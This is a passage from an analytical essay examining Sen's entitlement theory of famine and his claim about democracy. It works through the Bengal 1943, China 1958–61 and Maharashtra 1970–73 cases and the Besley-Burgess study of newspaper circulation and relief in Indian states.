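Amrita Rangasami complained in 1985 that Sen looked only at the end of a famine. For her, famine was the whole process by which people lost their assets and their strength, and mass death was only its last stage. The economist Utsa Patnaik similarly argued that food per head in Bengal had fallen by 30 per cent between the world wars, leaving peasants exposed to the inflation of 1943. Osmani answered that defining a race's winner as the first to reach the tape does not stop anyone from asking how the runner trained. He is right about the logic, but he acknowledged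 that Sen's case studies cover immediate causes much more than history.

### Could any famine refute the framework?

Osmani's main defence is that a food shortage can harm people only through their entitlements. A failed crop is a direct entitlement failure for the farmer who would have eaten it, and a trade entitlement failure for labourers who lose work or face higher prices. In 1988 Stephen Devereux tried to divide the victims in Wollo into richer people hit by the shortage and poorer people hit by a loss of entitlements. Osmani rebutted this by pointing out that both groups had lost entitlements, though for different reasons.

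If the defence counts every route from shortage to starvation as an entitlement failure, no harvest figure can disprove the claim that entitlement failure causes famine. Osmani accepts this and says the claim defines famine without explaining it. He notes one small exception, which is that the approach still rules out famines caused by seizure outside the law or by deliberate self-starvation.

Osmani answered de Waal's point about seizure by counting as entitlements only what people can lawfully obtain in practice, so a peasant whom rebels have robbed and no court will help has lost the entitlement as well as the grain. De Waal rightly objected that this makes the theory true by definition. If entitlements are whatever the law says people may have, the theory can be tested, and Mozambique counts against it. Under Osmani's definition, the theory covers Mozambique but predicts nothing about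 it.

Like double-entry bookkeeping, the entitlement framework can be useful even if no evidence could refute it, but then Sen's defenders cannot cite the Bengal famine as proof of it. Using the framework to say who lost what does produce testable claims. One is that labourers in Mymensingh starved because their wages bought 70 per cent less rice. Another is that famine was worst in the districts where wages lost the most purchasing power, though this fitted Bangladesh only loosely.

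Osmani gives two reasons for starting from entitlements rather than food totals. The first is that some famines happen without a fall in supply. This claim needs at least one clear case, and if Dyson is right about all five of Sen's famines, none of them is one. The second is that food totals cannot show why one group starves and another does not. This is the better reason to keep the framework, because it holds whatever the size of Bengal's harvest.

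### The link to Sen's claim about democracy

Sen's claim that democracies prevent famine does not logically depend on his account of Bengal. Voters and newspapers can press a government to act whether people are starving because rice is scarce or because they cannot afford it. But the claim does assume that governments can prevent famines once they try, and whether they can depends on the size of the shortage. If the country has enough food, a government can save the poor by giving them money or work. Bowbrick distinguished such cases from shortages so severe that people would starve even if food were shared perfectly. A government can then succeed only by bringing food in, which takes ships, money and a willing supplier, so an elected government under blockade might fail even if it greatly feared the voters.

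Pressure can also produce the wrong remedy. Ó Gráda shows that officials in London, Delhi and Calcutta spent the first half of 1943 insisting that Bengal had enough rice and blaming hoarders. The Calcutta Statesman, the province's most influential English-language daily, took the same line for months, berating traders and producers. When the search for hoards turned up only 100,000 tons, the Viceroy at first took this as a sign of how much food was available. In July he changed his mind and demanded imports. The war cabinet in London replied that hoarding had caused the shortage and that imports would not cure it. It offered at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley, although a Bengal minister had estimated in February that the rice crop fell 2.4 million tons short of the province's needs.

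Bowbrick concludes that the government of Bengal acted on Sen's diagnosis and that its failure refutes him. Officials did share Sen's belief that there was enough food. But Sen did not infer that imports were useless, and Osmani explains why that inference is wrong. A government can help earthquake victims without undoing the earthquake, and it can likewise bring in grain and give it to people who have lost their purchasing power. This works whether or not the harvest was short. Seizing traders' stocks works only if the traders have enough grain, and giving people only cash can fail if no more food arrives.

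Citizens who demand relief don't have to know what caused a famine, as long as they demand both food and money for the destitute. But a government may favour the diagnosis whose remedy is easiest to carry out. In September 1943 the British war cabinet again refused to divert ships to carry grain to India. If hoarding was to blame for the famine, the remedy was to search for hoards, which required no ships.

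## Why would elections and a free press stop a famine?

Sen argues that democracies prevent famine because their leaders fear losing office. When people fall into distress, reporters and opposition politicians make it known, and voters would punish a government that ignored it. Leaders foresee this and order relief, which is cheap and simple enough to work. If a government sends relief in the first bad months because it fears the next election, the famine doesn't happen and voters have no reason to punish the government. Researchers therefore can't test the argument by counting the governments that lost office after a famine, since the count would leave out every case in which the threat worked.

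Sen (1987), in *Africa and India*, called an active press perhaps the best early warning system a country can have. He added that press reports embarrass a government that fails to act and may cause it to lose the next election. In India, opposition parties have tended to demand relief after newspapers reported the distress, so censorship would weaken the opposition as well as the press. Dreze and Sen call this political pressure the "triggering mechanism" of Indian famine prevention. The relief procedures themselves came from the Famine Codes, which colonial officials had been free to ignore in 1943.

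### Information and incentives

The argument is that elections and a free press inform rulers that people are starving. They also give rulers an incentive to act, because rulers will face consequences if they let the starvation continue.

A ruler who has an incentive to prevent famine but lacks accurate information may do harm while trying to help, for example by taking grain from a district whose officials have falsely reported a record harvest. Without that incentive, a ruler can read accurate reports of mass death and still decide that the ships or money are needed elsewhere. British ministers were in roughly this position when they refused to spare ships for Bengal.

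An undemocratic government can still have some information about a famine and some motive to stop it. Officials can track grain prices and count the people asking for work, although they may hide what they find if bad news damages their careers. A dictator may fear a revolt or sincerely want to end hunger. A newspaper can also have some effect where nobody votes. Sen credits the Calcutta Statesman with helping to force the colonial government to provide relief, though the relief was late and weak. The paper had earlier blamed hoarders for the shortage, and its crusading editorials began only in mid-October 1943, about five months into the famine.

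The victims' own votes give a government only a weak incentive to prevent famine. Hamilton, in *Amartya Sen said no democracy, with a free press, has ever had*, explains that famines normally affect much less than 10 per cent of a population, so Sen's argument relies on news and public debate to turn a much larger group against the government. A swing of a few percentage points can decide a close election, but the victims may live in places where the governing party never expected to win, and some will be dead or far from home by polling day.

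### China, 1958–61

China's government had promised to end famine and had a system for distributing food across the country, yet it presided over the deadliest famine on record. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates ranging from 16.5 million deaths, by the demographer Ansley Coale in 1981, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter in 2010. The estimates differ partly because many deaths went unreported at the time.

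The famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to rapidly industrialise the country and reorganise farming. The state had already taken over the land. It banned private grain stores and private trade, fed villagers in communal kitchens and stopped them from moving elsewhere. After each autumn harvest it took part of the grain, a process called procurement, to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. Villagers whose commune had handed over too much had no lawful way to get more food unless the state sent some back.

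Local officials competed for credit in Beijing by reporting huge harvests, and nobody wanted to admit that their collective farm had failed. Dreze and Sen cite an estimate by the political scientist Thomas Bernstein that the national leaders overestimated their grain by 100 million tonnes in 1959–60. For comparison, the entire 1959 harvest of the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues studied was 123 million tonnes. The table's harvest and procurement figures cover those provinces, while its export figures, from Dreze and Sen, cover the whole country.

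| Year | Grain harvest per head (kg) | Share taken by the state | Net grain exports (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 279 | 15% | 1.9 |
| 1958 | 292 | 19% | 2.7 |
| 1959 | 246 | 24% | 4.2 |
| 1960 | 214 | 19% | 2.7 |

In 1959 the state took its largest share from a harvest that had fallen by 16 per cent per head, and it exported more grain than in any of the other years. Many villages ran out of food that winter, and deaths peaked in the first months of 1960.

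The government did not publicly admit the famine while it lasted, and people in one part of the country did not know what was happening in another. The party's newspaper, the People's Daily, praised several provinces for setting up communal kitchens. Almost all of those provinces had severe excess mortality, according to research by the demographer Xizhe Peng that Dreze and Sen quote.

Mao later acknowledged the lack of information. "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below," he told party officials in his *Talk At An Enlarged Working Conference Convened By The Central Committee* (January 1962). He was discussing "democratic centralism", the communist principle that party members may debate a decision before it is made but must obey it afterwards. He wanted franker discussion inside the party and did not consider letting voters remove it. Hamilton reports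 that Sen considered this view of democracy one-sided because it dealt only with information.

### Why productive regions lost more people

Meng and colleagues compared deaths in each Chinese province with the previous year's harvest between 1953 and 1982, allowing for population, city-dwellers and changes that affected every province in a given year. In ordinary years, deaths bore no clear relation to the size of the harvest. In the famine years, provinces that grew 10 per cent more grain, at a given population, had about 1.4 per cent more deaths. If China had simply run short of food, the provinces that grew the least should have suffered most.

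False harvest reports could have produced this result, so the researchers did not rely on the official figures. They estimated each province's harvest from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these factors related to output in years outside the Great Leap. They then checked the pattern in 511 counties with the 1990 census, using the number of survivors born in each year as a rough measure of how badly a county had suffered. Again, places with good farming conditions had suffered more.

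They argue that the state fixed procurement in advance and could not adjust it after a bad harvest. Officials often took more than a year to check a harvest, so the state generally based its targets on output from two or more years earlier. A simplified version of their example shows how this could starve the better farming region. Two rural regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of grain. The state expects a normal harvest four years in five, and it sets procurement so that all three get the same amount on average.

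| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Bad harvest, 20 per cent lower | 200 | 136 |
| Fixed procurement | 106 | 29 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 |
| Left in a bad year | 94 | 107 |

In the bad year Region A still grows far more than Region B, but it ends up with less than it needs. The total harvest is 336 tonnes and everyone together needs 300, so a state that knew the true figures and adjusted its demands could have fed them all. The city receives 134 tonnes in either year, which is more than it needs.

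To estimate how much this mattered, Meng and colleagues calculated the gap between the harvest the state probably expected in each province and the actual harvest. They found that death rates were higher where the shortfall was larger, and concluded that the inflexible system explained between 32 and 43 per cent of the famine's excess deaths. The lower figure allows for how zealously each province had carried out the Great Leap. Both figures include the harm from wrongly taking grain and the harm from the delay in sending any back, which the data cannot separate.

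Meng and colleagues' estimate of how much food remained in the countryside needs more caution than the rest of their study. They estimate that after procurement, the rural population had an average of 2,329 calories a day from the 1959 harvest, almost three times the 804 they treat as enough to prevent mass death. That threshold is very low for people doing farm work, although the average also exceeds the 1,871 calories they allow for heavy labour and healthy children. Provincial figures in Dreze and Sen are less reassuring, with 229 kg of grain available per rural person in Heilongjiang in 1960 but only 143 kg in Henan and 122 kg in Hebei. At the conversion rate Meng and colleagues use, 122 kg is about 1,200 calories a day. Even so, Henan had slightly more grain than Hebei and a much higher death rate, which supports their view that uneven distribution turned a shortage into mass death.

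### Were officials rewarded for taking too much?

*The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) links deaths in China's Great Leap famine to the ambitions of provincial leaders. Some leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee. Others were alternate members, who had less power and fewer privileges, and so had more to gain from impressing Beijing. Provinces run by alternates had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher, which was associated with roughly 1.11 more excess deaths per 1,000 people. Kung and Chen concluded that political rank alone explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

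Those figures are no longer safe to use. In *Expression of Concern* (2023), the editors of the American Political Science Review, which had published the article, warned that it might contain errors that made its core findings unreliable. The possible errors include misreported statistical models and mistakes in compiling or calculating the indicators. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can repeat the analysis to check.

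Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, instead compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. They should be similar in most other respects, so a jump in procurement at the line would suggest that rank itself was the cause. The difference there was three times the average difference between all alternates and all full members. This is better evidence that careers mattered, but it comes from one of the two researchers whose earlier article is in doubt. That problem affects the study by Meng and colleagues less, because only one of their five measures of zeal came from Kung and Chen's data, and their estimate without any measures of zeal is 43 per cent.

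### Ignorance or indifference?

A lack of information explains much of the Chinese disaster. The leaders exported grain and raised procurement partly because they believed harvests were much larger than they were. But some accurate information reached them. In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai raised the possibility of famine, about three months before the autumn procurement. According to Meng and colleagues, many other leaders did not believe that harvests had fallen or deaths had risen. Some argued that, if they had, poor enforcement of the collective system was to blame. Mao removed Peng from office, and procurement went ahead. With an opposition party and independent newspapers, politicians could have kept repeating the warning and reporters could have gone to the villages to check it.

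The government also had the means to help. It began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, drawing down 30 million tonnes of reserves and switching from exporting grain to importing it. At the ration that Meng and colleagues consider enough for heavy labour, those reserves would have fed more than 150 million people for a year.

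The Chinese evidence supports both roles and suggests bad incentives caused much of the bad information. Officials exaggerated because their careers depended on their superiors, and villagers could not punish them. The superiors could dismiss unwelcome reports because nobody could remove them from office for being wrong. More accurate statistics would have saved many lives, but the government would have had to protect the people who supplied them.

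It is harder to say how much elections or a free press would have achieved. No Chinese province had either, so comparisons between provinces can help explain how the system failed but cannot measure the effect of replacing it. The party also reduced the danger without them, cutting procurement from a peak of almost 30 per cent of the harvest to about 10 per cent by 1965, which left villages with a much larger margin for error.

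### What the argument assumes

The process Sen describes works only if people can see the harm and attribute it to the government, the remedy is cheap, and the victims or their allies can punish those who fail to provide it.

Famine is unusually visible because even a few deaths from starvation make news. Everyday undernutrition mostly doesn't make news, and Dreze and Sen observe that India's ordinary death rate remained well above China's without causing the kind of scandal a famine would.

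Blame for a famine is more open to dispute. A government can blame a drought, as China's did after 1961. Meng and colleagues describe propaganda campaigns that blamed the weather and corrupt officials, and another campaign that let peasants punish local leaders. An elected government can try the same excuses, but voters can accept that it did not cause the drought and still blame it for failing to send relief. Early newspaper reports help voters do this because ministers cannot later claim ignorance.

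Sen pointed out that India had avoided famine since independence, even though in 1983 it had less food per head (2,115 calories a day) than Sudan (2,122) or Ethiopia (2,162). The Indian government had paid cash wages for relief work, which left it with less to organise than if it had delivered all the food itself. But this kind of relief still requires money, competent officials and some stored grain, and a very poor or collapsed state may have none of these.

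Whether anyone can punish the government depends on who is starving. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), Alex de Waal compared famines with countries' scores for freedom of expression and found that very few famines had struck countries with above-average scores. Almost all the exceptions were in states too weak to act or among minorities that the government had targeted. In southern Sudan in 1988, for example, people starved under a parliamentary government that allowed relatively free expression. These exceptions fit Sen's assumptions well, but de Waal identified what they had in common after he knew where the famines had been. A stricter test would be to identify weak states and unprotected minorities first, and then check whether famine was more common among them.

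## How did India avert famine in the Maharashtra drought of 1970–73?

The best-documented case of an elected Indian government preventing a famine comes from Maharashtra, a western state of more than 50 million people where the harvest failed three years in a row. Dreze (1988), in *Famine Prevention in India*, reconstructed the episode from official statistics, household surveys and interviews with people who had been there. He cautioned that it shows India's system at its best, since it was one of the country's most successful relief operations. The state relied on a method that British officials had designed ninety years earlier.

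### The Famine Codes

For most of the nineteenth century, British officials in India improvised relief after starving people had begun to crowd into the towns, which was usually too late. A huge relief effort in Bihar in 1873–74 kept people alive, but an official Famine Commission complained in 1880 that "money was spent profusely". The Commission wanted rules that would make officials act early and cheaply, and each province then drew up its own Famine Code from a common draft.

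The Commission's diagnosis resembled the one Sen made a century later. Grain was usually on sale even in the worst districts, but drought had left labourers and village craftsmen with no money to buy it. The Codes therefore aimed to give them money and leave traders to bring the food.

Local officials watched for warning signs such as failed crops, rising prices, unusual migration and families selling their belongings. If they suspected distress, they could open test works, which offered hard labour for a low wage, and see how many people came. Once the government declared a famine, it had to offer work near home to everyone who asked. The work was typically building roads or canals, and it paid a cash wage just large enough to live on. People who could not work received free grain or meals.

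Requiring hard labour also limited who got relief. Officials could not investigate millions of applicants, but they expected only people in real need to accept the work at the pay offered. They had tried other deterrents, such as making people travel a long way for relief or live in a poorhouse to get it, but many people died because they stayed at home until they were too weak to recover.

Between 1880 and 1896, the colonial government was very successful at stopping local crop failures from turning into famines. But terrible famines followed in 1896–97, in 1899–1900 and, in Bengal, in 1943. Dreze gives four reasons. Officials could decline to apply the Famine Codes, as they did in Bengal. Wages on the relief works were so low that labourers grew weak and caught diseases. The government refused on principle to interfere with the grain trade, even in the late 1890s, when harvests failed across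 most of India and traders may not have had enough grain to bring. India kept exporting food during the famine of 1896–97. Finally, epidemics killed some people whom food alone would not have saved.

In Dreze's view, independence largely corrected the first three faults. The new government bought, stored and sold grain itself and spent more on relief. It also came under political pressure to respond whenever famine threatened, the change that matters most for Sen's argument.

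### Three failed harvests

Maharashtra, which includes Bombay (now Mumbai), had a fairly high average income for an Indian state, but its countryside was poor and less than a tenth of its cropped land was irrigated. Cereal output per head was already falling before the drought.

| Farming year | Cereal output per head (kg) | Yield (kg per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–68 | 124 | 548 |
| 1969–70 | 114 | 550 |
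| 1970–71 | 93 | 458 |
| 1971–72 | 83 | 427 |
| 1972–73 | 49 | 301 |

In the districts of Bhir, Sangli, Sholapur and Aurangabad, the last of these harvests was a fifth or less of the 1967–68 level.

The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, had famines in the same period. On Dreze's figures, six Sahel countries together grew about 137 kg of cereals per person in 1972 and 142 kg in 1973, while Maharashtra in its worst year grew only about a third as much. He made the comparison reluctantly, because the African figures are rough estimates. Unlike the Sahel countries, Maharashtra could draw on grain and money from the rest of a very large country.

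### Cash wages and smuggled grain

The state government promised work to everyone who wanted it. It was slow to keep the promise, and in one group of villages people could not get work until October 1972. But by May 1973, nearly 5 million men, women and children were attending relief works every day, and over twelve months the works provided about a billion days of employment. In Bhir, 35 per cent of the rural population attended on an average day between April and June. In 46 of 70 villages in the drought area, relief wages made up more than half of all income for the year.

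The labourers built roads and irrigation works and protected fields against erosion. When officials ran out of useful projects, they had people break stones, which produced nearly 30 million cubic metres of broken stone. In mid-1973 the average daily wage was only 1.90 rupees, which bought a little less than a kilogram of the staple cereals.

The decision to pay in cash was crucial because the government's own grain supply was weak. The authorities had banned private trade in grain between states and planned instead to sell everyone 12 kg a month at subsidised prices through nearly 30,000 Fair Price Shops. In 1973 the shops supplied an average of only 3.8 kg.

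Relief workers spent their wages on the open market, and prices in Maharashtra rose well above those in neighbouring states. This gave traders a strong reason to smuggle grain in. Former district officials told Dreze that the state government quietly approved of the smuggling and that they themselves had openly encouraged it, often because they feared riots. One said he had hijacked a load of government grain travelling by rail to Karnataka and emptied it into the nearest warehouse.

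Nobody recorded the smuggling, so Dreze inferred its size from a gap in the statistics. The harvest and the official supply together came to about 91 kg of grain per head in 1972–73, but a national household survey put consumption at about 140 kg. The difference is roughly 2.5 million tonnes, more than the government distributed. This estimate is probably too high, since Indian household surveys tend to overstate consumption, and some people may have described their usual meals rather than what they were actually eating. Cutting the survey figure by 20 per cent, the most that the usual error would justify, still leaves about 1.1 million tonnes unexplained.

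### Who ate less?

Relief and smuggling did not close the whole gap. In the ten worst-affected districts, rural people ate about 16 per cent less cereal than in 1967–68. The survey shows that this loss was spread much more evenly than if the poorest 30 per cent had borne it all, in which case they would have eaten roughly half their usual amount.

| Rural households in the ten districts | 1967–68 (kg per head a month) | 1972–73 (kg per head a month) | Change |
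|---|---|---|---|
| Large farmers | 15.6 | 12.8 | −18% |
| Small farmers (under 7.5 acres) | 13.4 | 11.1 | −17% |
| Farm labourers | 14.5 | 11.5 | −21% |
| Industrial workers | 13.2 | 12.0 | −9% |
| All households | 14.0 | 11.7 | −16% |

The drought-year sample had only 439 households, so small differences between the groups mean little. But studies of other droughts in western and southern India also found that farmers with plenty of land ate less.

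Like the families de Waal studied in Darfur, farmers chose to go hungry rather than sell what they would need the following season, and they could not easily borrow. Relief wages let labourers keep buying food. Their spending pushed up prices, so everyone who bought grain ate a little less.

As with Malthus's parish allowances, anyone who had to pay the higher price without receiving relief was in danger. Maharashtra mostly avoided this by offering work to anyone who came for it and free relief to households with no adult fit to work. Dreze doubted that the method could cope with a shortfall of 30 or 50 per cent.

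### Pressure from below

Most of the eyewitnesses Dreze questioned said that the state had honoured its guarantee of work. He attributed this partly to the ambitions of the district collectors, for whom a drought was a rare chance to distinguish themselves. These career officials each ran relief for an area that often held several million people.

The rest of his explanation is political. State legislators asked 696 questions about the drought in 1973 alone, and newspapers and magazines covered it extensively. Villagers who could not get work stopped officials' jeeps, sent their headmen to complain to higher authorities, or surrounded government offices in a protest called a *gherao*. Women, who often outnumbered men on public works in Maharashtra, were especially outspoken. Local politicians took up the villagers' demands to claim credit for new work sites. Protesters could also cite the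 government's own rules, because the state's relief manual, a descendant of the Famine Codes, instructed officials to provide employment for all.

This is good evidence that elections, news and protest all put pressure on the government, but weaker evidence that they caused the relief. The count of questions comes from 1973, when the works were already running on a large scale, and officials in a dictatorship can also fear riots.

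Maharashtra later made its emergency promise of work permanent. Its Employment Guarantee Scheme, which became law in 1977, let rural adults demand unskilled manual work whether or not there was a drought. This was close to the standing guarantee that Sen recommended in place of improvised relief. Hard work at low pay again discouraged better-off people from taking part. In one survey of 1,539 participants, nearly 90 per cent came from households with less than three acres of land, almost none of it irrigated.

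### How many people died?

Dreze concluded that mortality in Maharashtra had risen "little if at all", but two demographers who re-examined the records disagreed. Maharatna (1992), in *The Demography of Indian Famines*, compared the 1973 death rate of 13.6 per 1,000 people with the average of 12.2 for 1972 and 1974. The difference implies about 70,000 extra deaths, which is a minimum because 1972 was also a drought year.

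Maharatna's fuller estimate uses registered deaths. The registered death rate had been falling since 1966, and on that trend it would have fallen to 9.5 per 1,000 people in 1972 and 8.8 in 1973. The actual rates were 9.9 and 10.5. Correcting for unregistered deaths gives about 133,000 excess deaths over the two years. Dyson, in *Demographic Responses to Famines in South Asia*, puts the figure at around 130,000. The World Peace Foundation lists the episode as a famine.

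The larger estimate depends heavily on the assumption that death rates would have kept falling. The registered rate for 1973 was lower than the 1967–72 average of 11.2. But some increase is hard to deny, because registered deaths in 1973 were 7 or 8 per cent above the average of the previous two years, roughly twice the rise that population growth would explain.

Most of the extra deaths came between July and November 1973, after the rains had returned. Diarrhoeal diseases and fevers accounted for about a third of them, and mortality rose most among infants. Death rates increased most in districts with relatively good harvests. Dyson suggests that migration into those districts, perhaps from districts where crops had failed, may explain much of this. He does not dispute that relief went to the places that needed it most.

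Whether this was a famine depends on the definition. A death rate of 13.6 per 1,000 a year is about 0.4 per 10,000 a day, a fifth of the IPC's famine threshold, but this is an average for 50 million people, and conditions could have been much worse in some places. Maharatna thought that even 133,000 deaths might be an achievement in "damage limitation", given the severity of the drought. "Damage limitation" is a fairer description than "averted" if "averted" means that the drought killed hardly anyone.

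### Other explanations for the end of Indian famine

Democracy cannot be the whole reason India stopped having great famines, because they had become rare well before independence. Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines ‘Natural’ Or ‘Manmade’?*, dates the change to around 1915, with Bengal in 1943 as a late exception. He emphasises the role of better knowledge. In the 1890s a revenue officer could visit only a few dozen villages, and often learned of a crop failure months late, when emaciated people appeared on the roads. Better crop statistics, weather forecasts and disease control, along with officials' detailed records of each famine, helped later governments respond.

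Roy argues that a good theory must use a single variable to explain both the famines and their disappearance. Colonial rule fails this test because it lasted until 1947. But the test is too strict, since one cause may have reduced famine before 1915 and another may have prevented its return after 1947.

Railways are a strong candidate explanation for the earlier period. The economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson, whose 2010 article Roy quotes, found that a lack of rain made famine much worse in an average district before the railway arrived, but had almost no such effect afterwards. Trains let traders bring in grain from places with better harvests. But traders take grain to people who can pay for it. The famines of 1896–97 and 1899–1900 struck after the rail network had spread across India, and prices rose throughout the country. In Maharashtra, people could buy smuggled grain because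 the government was paying them wages.

Higher yields explain much less. Official figures show that grain output per head fell by about a third between the 1890s and the 1940s, while famines were becoming rarer. The economist Alan Heston thought output had kept ahead of population until about 1920 and lagged only after that. After independence, much of the growth in output replaced imports or went into government stores, so the grain available per head was no higher in 1985 than in 1961. In Maharashtra, yields had stagnated for years before they collapsed.

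Foreign grain is not a general explanation for how India averted famines either. American food aid was vital to relief in Bihar in 1966–67, but India got through the Maharashtra drought with few imports and little help from abroad.

The size of the country and its budget mattered more. The central government shared the cost of relief in Maharashtra, which came to about 1.5 billion rupees, enough to buy a million tonnes of grain. Colonial governments had far less to spend. According to Roy, their tax revenue was about 3 per cent of national income in 1931, whereas government spending in 1981 was 22 per cent. A large country can also move food between regions. In 1977–78 Punjab grew more than five times as much cereal per head as Gujarat, yet people in the two states ate nearly the same amount.

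These advantages help only if a government decides to use them. Bengal had railways and a Famine Code in 1943, but officials chose not to declare a famine. Maharashtra had the railways, the rules, the national budget and an elected government, so its experience alone cannot show how much the elections and newspapers contributed. A better test would compare Indian states that faced similar droughts but differed in how many people read newspapers and how closely parties fought elections.

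## Do newspapers and contested elections make governments respond?

In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), Besley and Burgess compared Indian states that faced similar shocks but differed in newspaper circulation and in how closely parties fought elections. They found that state governments responded more strongly to poor harvests and floods where circulation was higher. They also found weaker evidence that governments responded more strongly where elections were closer.

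*Mass Media and Political Accountability* (Besley, Burgess and Prat, 2002) argues that newspapers matter because most voters cannot see for themselves how a government treats the victims of a disaster. It gives the example of a region with fifty villages, one of which floods. Only the people in that village would know whether the government helped if there were no news media. News coverage lets voters in the other forty-nine find out too, and they have reason to care because their own village may flood next.

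### A politician who wants to be re-elected

Besley and Burgess turned this idea into a model with two terms of office. During the first term, a shock such as a drought hits some vulnerable people, and the politician in power decides how much effort to put into helping them. The politician may be altruistic, selfish or opportunistic, and voters do not know which. An altruistic politician always does everything possible, a selfish one does nothing, and an opportunistic one helps only if it improves the chance of re-election.

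Vulnerable voters who learn that the politician made an effort can rule out the selfish type, so they vote for another term. The victims may learn of the effort from experience or from the news, and other vulnerable people only from the news. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of victims and of other vulnerable people who learn of it. If victims make up a fraction *β* of the vulnerable, the informed share is

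*s = βp + (1 − β)q*

Both *p* and *q* are zero with no effort. They rise with effort, and rise faster where the news media reach more people. Newspapers in the model therefore publicise help but never expose neglect. A government that neglects vulnerable people still loses votes, because those who are uninformed stay home on election day. Sen put more weight on newspapers that embarrass a government.

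Everyone else votes on other grounds. The share of them who back the incumbent, *v*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *2b − a*, so its average is *b*. If *γ* is the vulnerable share of the population and *σ* their turnout, the incumbent wins when

*γσs + (1 − γ)v > ½*

An opportunist keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. If holding office is worth *Ω* and each unit of effort costs 1, that point comes where

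*Ω × γσ / [2(b − a)(1 − γ)] × (extra informed share per unit of effort) = 1*

The middle term measures how much informed voters raise the incumbent's chance of winning. Suppose that 40 per cent of people are vulnerable, 60 per cent of them turn out, and the incumbent's support among everyone else could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent. Raising the informed share from 50 to 60 per cent then raises the incumbent's chance of winning from about 17 to 27 per cent. If their turnout were 90 per cent, the same increase would add 15 percentage points instead of 10.

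Effort therefore rises with the reach of the media, turnout and the number of vulnerable people. Besley and Burgess conclude that it also rises when the incumbent's expected support, *b*, is lower, which they interpret as stronger competition. This prediction is more fragile because it depends on *a* staying fixed. Lowering *b* alone narrows the range of possible results, so each extra vote is more likely to be decisive. If *a* fell by the same amount, effort would not change. More generally, an opportunist who is certain to win or lose has no reason to help anyone.

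### Comparing sixteen states

Besley and Burgess tested the model on India's sixteen main states between 1958 and 1992. State governments there run most relief. Central and state governments owned only about 2 per cent of newspapers. Daily circulation varied widely between states, averaging 15 copies per 100 people in Kerala and fewer than two in Orissa.

They measured the government's response in two ways, by the grain that the state distributed at controlled prices and by its spending on "calamity relief", which covers drinking water, medicine, food, housing and repairs. The shocks were falls in grain output per head and flood damage to crops. In simplified form, they estimated

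*response = state effect + year effect + d × shock + f × circulation + k × (shock × circulation)*

along with controls for income, population, city-dwellers and money from the central government. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Kerala's habit of distributing far more grain than Madhya Pradesh. The year effect removes anything that affected all the states at once, such as a national change of policy. The number *f* shows whether states with more newspapers provide more relief in general. The number *k* matters more for Sen's argument, because it shows whether the same shock brings a bigger response where people buy more newspapers.

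On the general level of relief, Besley and Burgess report that 1 per cent higher newspaper circulation was associated with 2.4 per cent more public food distribution and 5.5 per cent more calamity relief. These figures appear to be eight or nine times too high. The coefficients in their tables, combined with average circulation and relief, give increases of about 0.26 and 0.69 per cent, so the published figures probably describe a rise in circulation of about 10 per cent. The association is still statistically significant, but much smaller than reported.

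Governments also responded more strongly to shocks where newspaper circulation was higher. When food output fell by 10 per cent, public food distribution rose by 1 per cent in a state with median circulation and by 2.28 per cent in a state at the 75th percentile. The coefficients imply that each rupee of flood damage to crops raised relief by about 0.10 rupees in a state with two newspapers per 100 people and by 0.23 rupees in a state with ten.

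Even after more than doubling, the response involves very little grain. The average state grew 218 kg of grain per head and distributed 20 kg. A 10 per cent fall in output is a loss of about 22 kg, and a 2.28 per cent rise in distribution replaces less than half a kilogram of it. The measure leaves out traders' grain and whatever people bought with relief wages, as in Maharashtra, so people did not necessarily go without the rest. But the extra grain that Besley and Burgess detected could not have prevented a famine by itself.

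### Is it really the newspapers?

States where many people read newspapers may also have better schools, stronger unions or more capable officials. The state effects control for these differences only if they stay constant. In Kerala, circulation ranged from 7 to 32 copies per 100 people over the period, so anything else that changed there at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of newspapers.

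To address this problem, Besley and Burgess replaced actual grain output with output predicted from rainfall, so that a harvest lost to bad farm policy would not count as a shock. The result barely changed. They also separated newspapers by language and found that only those in languages other than Hindi and English were associated with a stronger government response. Papers in regional languages are more likely to report a local crop failure, and poor villagers are more likely to be able to read them. General social progress would probably have raised the circulation of English and Hindi papers too, so it is a less likely explanation for the result.

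The language result is good evidence against a vague "development" explanation, but it doesn't explain why Hindi papers had no similar effect. Hindi was the main newspaper language in Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh, and Hindi papers there presumably reported local disasters to local readers. If local news is what counts, they should have mattered too. Perhaps too few people bought them, or perhaps governments in the north differed in some way the comparison did not capture.

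In their most ambitious check, Besley and Burgess used newspaper ownership as an instrument, meaning something that affects relief only by changing circulation. They reasoned that fewer people buy a newspaper that a government or party can easily silence, because they trust it less. Circulation was indeed lower where political parties owned a larger share of the titles, and higher where societies and associations did. When they used only the part of circulation that ownership predicted, higher circulation still went with more relief, and the estimated effects were larger than before.

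This check is less secure than it looks. Party-owned papers may be common in states where parties also hand out relief differently, so ownership may affect relief directly. Besley and Burgess tested for this and found no problem, but their test only checks whether the different kinds of ownership give consistent results, which could all be wrong in the same way. Ownership is also a weak predictor of circulation, with test statistics of 5.7 and 5.9 against a common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. This weakness magnifies the error from even a small direct effect of ownership on relief. Their ownership data also covered only the number of titles, so a party newsletter counted as much as a large daily.

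### Turnout and close elections

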